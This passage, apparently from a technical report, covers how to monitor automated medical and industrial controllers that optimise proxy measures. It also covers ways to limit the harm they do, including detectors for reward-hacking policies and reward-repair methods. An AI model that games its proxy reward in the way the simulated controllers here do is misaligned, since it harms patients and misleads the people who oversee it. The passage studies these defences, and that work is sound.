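Counts of unsafe events can warn of a major accident, but they are proxies too, and an optimiser can learn to keep them low. Checking whether any proxy still tracks its outcome requires measuring the outcome at least occasionally, which takes far more data than measuring the proxy.

Suppose a hospital compares patients treated with a controller to an equal number treated without it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two groups, each group needs about

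$$n=\frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a measurement with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose average differs by $\Delta$ between the groups, the number is

$$n=\frac{7.85\times 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, where 1.96 reflects the significance level and 0.84 the power.

A trial needs about 9,400 patients per group to detect a fall in the rate of a serious outcome from 41% to 39%, but only about 35 per group to detect a 10-point rise in time in range with a standard deviation of 15 points. At the pace at which the FiO2-C trial recruited infants, recruiting the larger sample would take nearly 90 years.

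Large harms are much easier to detect than small ones. Detecting a difference in deaths as large as the one in CAST (7.7% against 3.0%) takes only about 360 patients per group. A hospital with 500 patients in each group would probably notice a harm that large, but it could not reliably detect a change of less than about 9 percentage points in an outcome that affects 41% of patients. It needs other kinds of evidence to detect smaller changes.

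### Comparison groups after launch

Randomisation gives the clearest evidence of a gap between proxy and outcome. A hospital that cannot switch on an alert everywhere at once can randomly choose which wards get it first, then compare patient outcomes on wards with and without it. This needs more patients than the standard sample-size formula suggests, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The comparison also ends when the last ward gets the alert, so it misses any later deterioration in the alert's performance.

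*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. The result is good evidence that the alert sped up treatment, but early antibiotics are a proxy for survival. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured anything beyond how well the software identified sepsis.

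Results are hard to interpret without randomisation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious. Part of the difference may therefore come from the staffing or the patients.

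A before-and-after comparison avoids this bias by counting every patient, whether or not staff responded. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* used this design at Michigan Medicine, with data from September 2021 to December 2023. However, other changes during those 28 months can be mistaken for effects of the software.

A hospital can also permanently keep a small random group of patients out of automated scoring. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for the ASPRE score, which estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy with high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores. Women in the held-back group would get the usual care without a score. The group would mainly supply retraining data unaffected by the score,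 but it would also show whether women with a score do better.

Women in the held-back group lose whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group the score would eventually become inaccurate for everyone. They prove that the total loss need only grow with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean four times the loss. This is a convincing case for holding back a group when the score is national. At a single hospital, an acceptably small group would rarely reveal a difference in outcomes. If the score cut pre-eclampsia from 3% to 2%, detecting the difference would take about 3,800 women in each group.

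### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital can link the controller's log to death registers and later clinic visits, which costs less than a trial. But *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that confirmed outcomes often arrive late or never. If a network of units treats 500 infants a year and assesses them at age two, a faulty controller will have been used on 1,000 infants before the first assessment.

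Linked records also need a baseline for comparison. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) tracks cancer patients' deaths in excess of the known death rate of the general population. In simulations, estimating the baseline from a decent amount of data caused few problems, but a model of the wrong form could distort the monitoring considerably, and more data would not fix that.

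Someone also has to check the records. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic sepsis label in their evaluation does not always match doctors' review of the charts. Reviewing a random sample helps, but a small sample can miss many errors. If doctors review 100 patients whom the model did not flag and find no missed case, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 3%, or 300 in 10,000 such patients.

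### Correcting a soft sensor

Plants usually get their answer within hours, because a laboratory can measure product quality directly. Engineers use the result to correct the soft sensor as well as to check it. The usual method, which Lawrence and colleagues describe as more popular than retraining, is bias updating: shifting the sensor's output towards the laboratory's result. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, explain how plants do this. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

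1. At 8:00 an operator takes a sample and flips a switch that records the time. The soft sensor's estimate at that moment is 2.0% impurity.
2. At noon the laboratory reports 2.6%. The estimate has meanwhile risen to 2.3%.
3. The operator decides whether the result is believable and accepts it.
4. The control system subtracts the laboratory's result from the 8:00 estimate, which gives an error of −0.6.
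5. To avoid jolting the controller, the system applies only part of the correction. If it takes 30%, it subtracts −0.18 from the current estimate, which rises from 2.3% to 2.48%.

Using the noon estimate in step 4 would give an error of only −0.3, half the true error of −0.6. If every later sample shows the same true error, the correction reaches −0.39 after three samples, or about a day at one sample per shift.

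Laboratory results can also be wrong. Siang and colleagues mention instruments that drift and sampling pipes that still contain old material. The operator can therefore reject a result, but an operator who rejects every surprising result will also discard the ones that show the soft sensor is failing.

A sensor's accuracy at launch does not reliably predict how much correction it will need later. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* compared six advanced soft sensors with a simple three-input reference sensor on data from a refinery's cracking unit. When the researchers mixed old and new data at random, the reference sensor had the largest average error (0.121, against 0.104 to 0.110 for the advanced sensors). But near the end of the record, when operating conditions seem to have changed, it kept following the measurements while all the advanced sensors drifted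 away from them.

### Charting the residual

Bias updating can hide a failing model, because the corrected estimate stays close to the laboratory's result while the correction keeps growing. Engineers should therefore chart the difference between the uncorrected estimate and the laboratory's result.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors that would look harmless one at a time. If $e_t$ is how far the uncorrected estimate falls below laboratory result number $t$, the chart plots

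$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+e_t-k),$$

where $k$ is an allowance for ordinary noise. An alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second chart covers errors in the other direction.

Suppose the errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the engineer sets $k=0.1$ and $h=1$. If the soft sensor starts to read 0.2 too low, $C_t$ gains about 0.1 per sample and the alarm sounds after roughly ten samples, or three and a half days at one sample per shift. An alarm triggered by a single error above 0.6 would take about two weeks on average to sound, and would give slightly more false alarms.

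The chart detects only a change from the baseline period. If a proxy was wrong from the first day, as health cost was as a proxy for health need, the residual stays steady and the chart raises no alarm. The chart also needs the proxy and the outcome on the same scale, which is easy when both measure impurity and hard when, for example, the proxy is oxygen saturation and the outcome is eyesight.

### Sensor faults that feedback hides

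A controller can make a broken sensor look perfect. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) considers a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current. The measured current is

$$y_m=y+f+\omega,$$

where $y$ is the true current, $f$ the sensor fault and $\omega$ random noise. The controller brings $y_m$ to the setpoint, so the true current settles at the setpoint minus $f$.

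Suppose the setpoint is 100 amperes and the sensor begins to read 5 amperes too high. Without feedback, the display would rise to 105 and an operator might notice, but a feedback controller reduces the current until the display shows 100 again. The true current is then 95, and the device makes about 5% less hydrogen. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes more generally that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect.

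The gap still shows up in signals other than the controlled variable. The controller now applies a lower voltage than usual for a displayed 100 amperes, and a hydrogen flow meter reads low. Plants can therefore monitor the controller's own output and at least one measurement that the controller does not use. For an infant on automated oxygen, that measurement could come from a blood sample. The second measurement must not be prone to all the same faults as the first, because two thermometers under the same layer of deposits may agree and both be wrong.

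A fault can change a controller's actions with little effect on outcomes. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated ventilation in 20 zones of a building over 30 days. A controller with imperfect carbon dioxide sensors made different decisions from one given the true levels 2.6% of the time, and 7.0% of the time when the sensors drifted eight times as fast. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Smoothing the sensor readings raised the share of differing decisions from 2.6% to 6.3% without improving the building's performance.

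Sensor drift could do little damage to air quality in the simulation, though, because even a controller with perfect information cut the time above the carbon dioxide limit only from 48%, with no control, to 41%. The result is a good reason to measure outcomes instead of counting wrong actions, but it doesn't show that sensor drift is harmless in a plant where the controller has more effect.

Feedback can also mislead anyone who searches old records for a gap. In a distillation column, controllers and operators add reflux to restore purity when it falls, so the records can show high reflux alongside poor purity. Siang and colleagues warn that an analyst who ignored the physics would wrongly conclude that reflux harms separation. Operators get a more reliable answer from a planned test, in which they change one input slightly and watch the response.

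### How a successful alert spoils its own evidence

Hospitals have a related problem with predictions, because a model looks less accurate the more its alerts help doctors prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those 40 cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. Someone checking the hospital's records would conclude that 20% of flagged patients were at risk, when the right figure was 40%.

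A model retrained on these records will estimate a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital treats only patients above 30%, the next 100 get no treatment and 40 deteriorate instead of 20. The records often don't show who received extra treatment because of the alert.

This kind of contamination happens only when doctors act on the alert. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. When staff ignore most alerts, the validation data stay fairly clean, but the alerts also do little for patients.

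The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful model can look better after launch. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy. It keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient:

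| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | Overall survival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The hospital has withdrawn treatment from exactly the patients who benefited from it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

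Whether a rising AUROC is good news depends on what the hospital did before and what it does now. In the simple case van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, there are two kinds of patient, and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody:

| Treated before | Treated now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
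| Nobody | Patients with the best outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with the best outlook | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after launch, the model has changed nobody's outcome and was therefore useless for deciding on treatment. Hospitals that monitor only accuracy could withdraw a good model and keep a bad one.

### Monitoring patients despite the alert

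One way to avoid the problem is to monitor only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. They are mostly low-risk, so their overall event rate is misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead use a form of CUSUM chart to compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. This works if doctors' treatment choices depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if the bias from any unrecorded facts they use stays constant.

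The researchers tried the chart on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the calculator that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate. But if doctors trust an alert enough to treat every high-risk patient, hardly anyone is left to monitor, and detection slows.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several monitoring charts for a simulated model of hospital readmission. Doctors could give patients a follow-up appointment or discharge them without one. A simple chart that ignored the effect of treatment was fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising the appointments sped up detection when risk changed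 among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risk changed among those without one. Doctors rarely chose to give appointments, so randomisation moved patients out of the larger group, those without an appointment, and into the smaller one.

The best charts in these simulations tested for overconfident predictions in any listed group of patients. This test can be done without randomisation, but the hospital must then assume that it has recorded everything that influenced doctors' decisions, which it cannot verify. An alarm may also mean only that the model was slightly wrong for a small group from the start.

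Checking accuracy separately for each patient group can reveal failures that an average hides. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of patients and stays the same in the rest, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. But each group has less data than the whole, and a hospital that runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. These checks also miss failures in groups that nobody thought to define.

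### Looking for unusual policies

When the outcome is unavailable, a change in the controller's behaviour may still be a warning sign. Pan and colleagues tested this on the policies from their traffic and pandemic simulations. They chose one policy with acceptable results as the trusted policy, then ran each of the others in simulation and compared its action probabilities at each step with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They treated a large difference as a sign of reward hacking.

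The researchers tried three such detectors on five tasks, with 10 to 23 policies per task, and used AUROC to measure how well each detector separated bad policies from good ones. Scores ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89. Every detector scored below 0.60 on at least one task, and none was best on all five.

A detector of this kind cannot distinguish a policy that is better than the trusted one from a policy that is worse, but an unusual policy is still a good reason to look at the outcome more closely. The detector can also miss harm that builds up from nearly normal actions, as in the glucose simulation, so a normal-looking policy is weak evidence of safety. A detector for insulin controllers should therefore compare the patient's condition as well as the doses.

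### What regulators ask for after launch

The FDA's main document on changes to AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer can describe future updates to a model and the tests each update must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application, but must implement them exactly as planned, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

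The engineering company StarFish Medical describes one of the guidance's examples, a monitor that warns of instability in intensive care patients. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a set margin. The false alarm rate and sensitivity both measure detection, so an update could pass without any evidence about patients' survival. The plans are also optional, and RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use one between 2023 and 2025.

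A change control plan covers a manufacturer's changes to a model, but not checks on whether an unchanged model still works. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, but this created no new duties. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. They want formal statistical tests to replace manual and sporadic checks.

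The European Union requires more. Under its Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must collect data on safety and performance throughout a device's life, and those with medium- or high-risk devices must update a safety report every one or two years. Manufacturers must also choose in advance a method for detecting statistically significant rises in minor incidents, and report any they find. The EU's AI Act also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. This requirement was due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

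Neither the FDA nor the European authorities specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Hospitals therefore have to decide much of this themselves. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) suggests agreeing before launch on warning signs, such as more missed cases or worse results in one group, and naming someone with authority to pause the system.

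Incident reports cannot replace this kind of monitoring, because people file them only when they suspect the device. If a controller raised the rate of a serious complication from 39% to 41%, no individual case would look unusual, and doctors would have no reason to report any of them.

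## How can harm be limited when the proxy is wrong?

A hospital may need years of records to discover that its controller relies on a misleading proxy, and the controller keeps treating patients in the meantime. Designers therefore also try to limit the damage a controller can do before anyone notices. They can change how they train it, restrict what it may do once it runs, or let a separate system or a person stop it.

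### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when a policy departs from a base policy, because a proxy is least reliable in situations the base policy rarely produces.

The simplest penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. Chatbot developers commonly use it, but it suits a controller badly if small changes in its actions add up, as they did in the glucose simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy brings about each situation. Training maximises

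$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1,$$

where $J$ is the proxy reward and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time that a policy spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less.

Suppose that glucose is very high 1% of the time under the base policy and 20% of the time under a new one, and that the policies don't otherwise differ. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is then 1.9. If glucose were very high only 0.1% of the time under the base policy, the square root would be 6.3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which chatbot developers use, would only about double, from 0.43 to 0.88, so penalizing it does less to deter a new policy from making rare situations common.

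The theory also suggests a weight, $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. These are the true rewards in three simulated settings, where closer to zero is better:

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
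| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

For glucose, the penalty on situations and actions prevented the disaster and still achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only 11%. Both figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried several weights and reported the one with the best true reward. A hospital that needs a proxy could not measure the true reward easily enough to choose the weight this way.

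The penalty also preserves any flaws in the base policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested in four small grid worlds whether any penalty weight would make the penalised score favour the best policy over both the safe starting policy and the one that exploits the proxy. With policies that nearly always took their preferred action, such a weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, depending on the world. A weight that fails this test may still allow a partial improvement, but the results show that a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit can also rule out the best policy.

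Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the learner's experience instead. When a reward differs noticeably from what the learner expected, the computer trains two trial copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the learner's current estimate of value and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In seven simulated tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. In the three robot tasks among them, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

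The screening needs some early experience that contains no exploits. Without that experience, the method did no better than ordinary training. It is therefore a reasonable defence against a sensor fault that a controller comes across later and learns to trigger. It would not help the glucose controller that was rewarded for low costs, because that reward was wrong from the start.

### Stopping early

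In the invented ore plant, training on tonnage raised profit to 500 dollars a day and then drove it down to a loss of 1,000. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer must first state the largest plausible angle $\theta$ between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Training then stops at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert.$$

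The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour, where $\eta$ lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation. On the right, $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the highest rate at which the proxy can rise in any direction.

In the ore plant, tonnage rises fastest when both ores increase together, by 1.41 tonnes per unit of change. Once the rich ore runs out, the rate drops to 1, or 71% of the maximum. The angle between tonnage and profit is about 72degrees, and its sine is 0.95. Because 71% is below 0.95, a designer who knew the angle would stop exactly at the peak in profit, but one who believed it was at most 40 degrees (sine 0.64) would carry on to the loss, because 71% is above 0.64.

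Caution can also mean forgoing some reward. If poor ore actually earned a dollar a tonne, the designer who allowed for 72 degrees would stop at 1,100 dollars a day, although running at full capacity would earn 1,400. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential. The angle is the weak point because estimating it requires some measurements of the true reward or an expert's judgement of it.

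### Training for the worst case

Instead of trusting one proxy, a designer can consider every true reward that would be compatible with it. The max-min method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that the designer knows the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under a reference policy. With both rewards in standard units, the true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus an unknown part that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the unknown part is lowest in exactly the situations that the new policy makes more common. If the new policy raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least

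$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},$$

and training maximises this guaranteed gain.

The guarantee is often weak. With $g=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, a correlation of 0.7 gives a guaranteed gain of −0.01, so improvement is not guaranteed. A correlation of 0.9 raises the guaranteed gain to 0.46. If the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never produces, the worst case has no lower limit.

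In five simulated settings, including the glucose controller, max-min training gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and its true rewards were competitive. The worst-case result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained the policies for the same worst case they used to judge them. In a more independent test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic settings. Max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest spread over much of the range of correlations.

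A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as infections and lockdown severity, with unknown weights. This rules out absurd worst cases and shows which quantity a policy is most likely to neglect. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a quantity the designers had left out. Using several proxies protects patients only if the proxies don't all omit the same thing. The researchers did not try the variant on glucose control, where choosing the right quantities would have required clinical knowledge.

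### Repairing the reward with feedback

People who cannot write down a complete reward may still recognise a bad result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to correct a proxy step by step:

1. The computer trains a policy on the present reward.
2. It records what happens under this policy and under a reference policy.
3. A judge looks at pairs of recordings, one from each policy, and picks the better one.
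4. The computer learns a correction and adds it to the proxy. It changes as little as possible where the proxy already ranked a pair correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, it mainly lowers the reward of the worse recording.
5. The cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four simulated settings. With the same limit on feedback, the method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch.

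For glucose, each round compared each of 39 recordings from one policy with each of 39 from the other, a total of 1,521 comparisons. A recording could cover almost a week. At a minute per comparison, one round would take a doctor about 25 hours. Grading each of the 78 recordings once might supply nearly the same information. No doctor took part, because so many expert judgements would have cost too much. The researchers instead simulated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors.

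Health also eventually got worse again when the researchers trained new glucose policies on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. Real judges can also be wrong in the same way as the proxy. After the 2001 Leuven trial, many intensive care doctors would have preferred a recording with glucose at 100 mg/dL to one at 160, and a reward repaired with their answers would have favoured the target that raised mortality in NICE-SUGAR.

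### Limits on a running controller

A designer can set hard limits that apply whatever the reward, by capping the dose, forbidding certain readings, or restricting how fast an action may change. The limit on a reading must include a margin for measurement error and for how far the true value could move before the next check. Suppose that glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL, that it can fall by 2 mg/dL a minute, and that the sensor may read 10 mg/dL too high. With a check every five minutes, the controller has to keep the reading above 90 mg/dL. With a check every hour, the minimum reading would rise to 200 mg/dL, which is itself unhealthy.

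Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, have the policy choose both the treatment and the time of the next check. They prove that if the safety limits applied at the checks are tightened enough, the patient also stays safe between checks with high probability. In their experiments, letting the policy choose the check times improved both safety and treatment compared with equally spaced checks.

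Limiting how fast a controller can change its output gives staff time to react. If an oxygen controller may add at most 5 percentage points a minute, a slipped probe cannot cause it to raise an infant's oxygen from 30% to 100% in less than 14 minutes. But an infant who needs 100% also has to wait at least 14 minutes. A rate limit also doesn't stop the output from drifting slowly to a harmful level, so the controller needs an absolute limit as well.

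When a controller reaches its limits or loses its signal, control often returns to a person, who may be out of practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced computer-aided detection. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed, but the drop is a good reason to schedule regular practice in manual control.

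### A separate protective system

A controller's built-in limits fail if its sensor fails, so plants install a second system used only to shut the process down. Suppose that a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years and that the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, an accident happens once in 1,000 years. If both systems use the same sensor and half of the loop's failures are sensor faults, the shutdown system cannot detect those faults, and an accident happens about once in 20 years.

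IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants (second edition, 2016), grades protective functions by how often they fail when needed. A level 2 function, for example, fails on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands. Engineers may share a device between control and protection only if an analysis shows that the overall risk remains acceptable. They can credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

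A protective system may sit idle for years, so only a test reveals that it has failed. If it fails unnoticed at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and technicians test it every $T$ years, the average chance that it is broken is roughly $\lambda T/2$. For a system that fails once in 50 years, that is 1% if it is tested yearly and 5% if it is tested every five years. The test must also reproduce the real hazard, which the alarm test at Texas City did not.

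An optimiser can raise the accident rate without altering the safety shutdown system. The accident rate is the number of times a year the system is needed, multiplied by its chance of failing each time. If the optimiser runs the plant closer to its limits and the system is needed ten times as often, accidents also become ten times as common. Plants should therefore count shutdowns and near-shutdowns after installing an optimiser, even if every shutdown worked.

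At the bedside, a second sensor of the same kind is often not enough. Another oximeter would reveal a slipped probe, but a second BIS monitor would probably give the same wrong reading as the first when a patient is awake and paralysed. A minimum anaesthetic rate that doesn't depend on the index would give better protection.

The FDA's September 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers devices that adjust treatment based on a patient's own measurements. It addresses faulty or missing sensor signals, a fallback mode for when automatic control cannot continue, and whether users understand what the device is doing. IEC 60601-1-10, a 2007 standard amended in 2013 and 2020, sets requirements for developing such controllers and calls for a fallback mode. Both deal mainly with whether the device controls its measurement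 safely, and they don't establish that the measurement is the right target.

The European Union is drafting Annex 22, a set of rules for AI in medicines manufacturing. For critical uses, the 2025 draft allowed only models with fixed parameters that always give the same output for the same input, according to Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing this restriction after the public consultation, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA held an expert workshop in summer 2026, and publication is planned for early 2027, according to minutes from EMA (2026).

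Freezing a model after validation prevents it from learning new ways to exploit its proxy, but also from adapting when a catalyst ages. The manufacturer therefore has to check the model against laboratory samples.

### What people can catch

A person who sees only the controller's proxy, like the operator at Texas City, can rarely tell that the proxy is wrong. People are more likely to notice when they have information the controller lacks. A nurse can see that an infant is blue or has stopped breathing, and an operator walking through the plant can hear a pump running dry.

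People often defer to the machine even when they have independent information. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, showing them each image along with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

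Explaining a model's answers may do little to protect clinicians from its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with a deliberately biased model, which, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the 2.2-point improvement could be due to chance.

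These were tests of diagnosis, with one decision per case. Supervising a controller is probably harder, because people have little reason to keep checking when it runs for long periods without a fault. Hospitals can make supervision easier by displaying the controller's actions as well as their results. If an infant's oxygen saturation stays at 92% while the controller raises the supplied oxygen from 30% to 60%, the infant is getting worse even though the saturation is on target. An alarm on the supplied oxygen would draw attention to that. For single decisions, clinicians can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, though the extra time reduces the labour saved.

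### Matching safeguards to failures

| What is wrong | What helps | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pushes the proxy beyond its tested range | Penalty for departing from a base policy, early stopping, hard limits | A base policy or limits known to be safe |
| The sensor is faulty | Separate sensor and shutdown system | Faults that don't affect both sensors, and realistic tests |
| The reward omits something people can recognise | Reward repair | Many judgements from people who know what a good result looks like |
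| The proxy is imperfect in unknown ways | Worst-case training | A reliable estimate of its correlation with the outcome |
| Changing the proxy does not improve the outcome | None of these | A different target |

Keeping a controller close to present practice does not prevent harm when that practice is itself harmful. Doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide before CAST, so a controller that imitated them would have kept giving the drugs. Limits on a controller can prevent harm without producing a benefit. In the glucose trials, the better software in TGC-fast avoided the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR, but patients still gained nothing from tight control.
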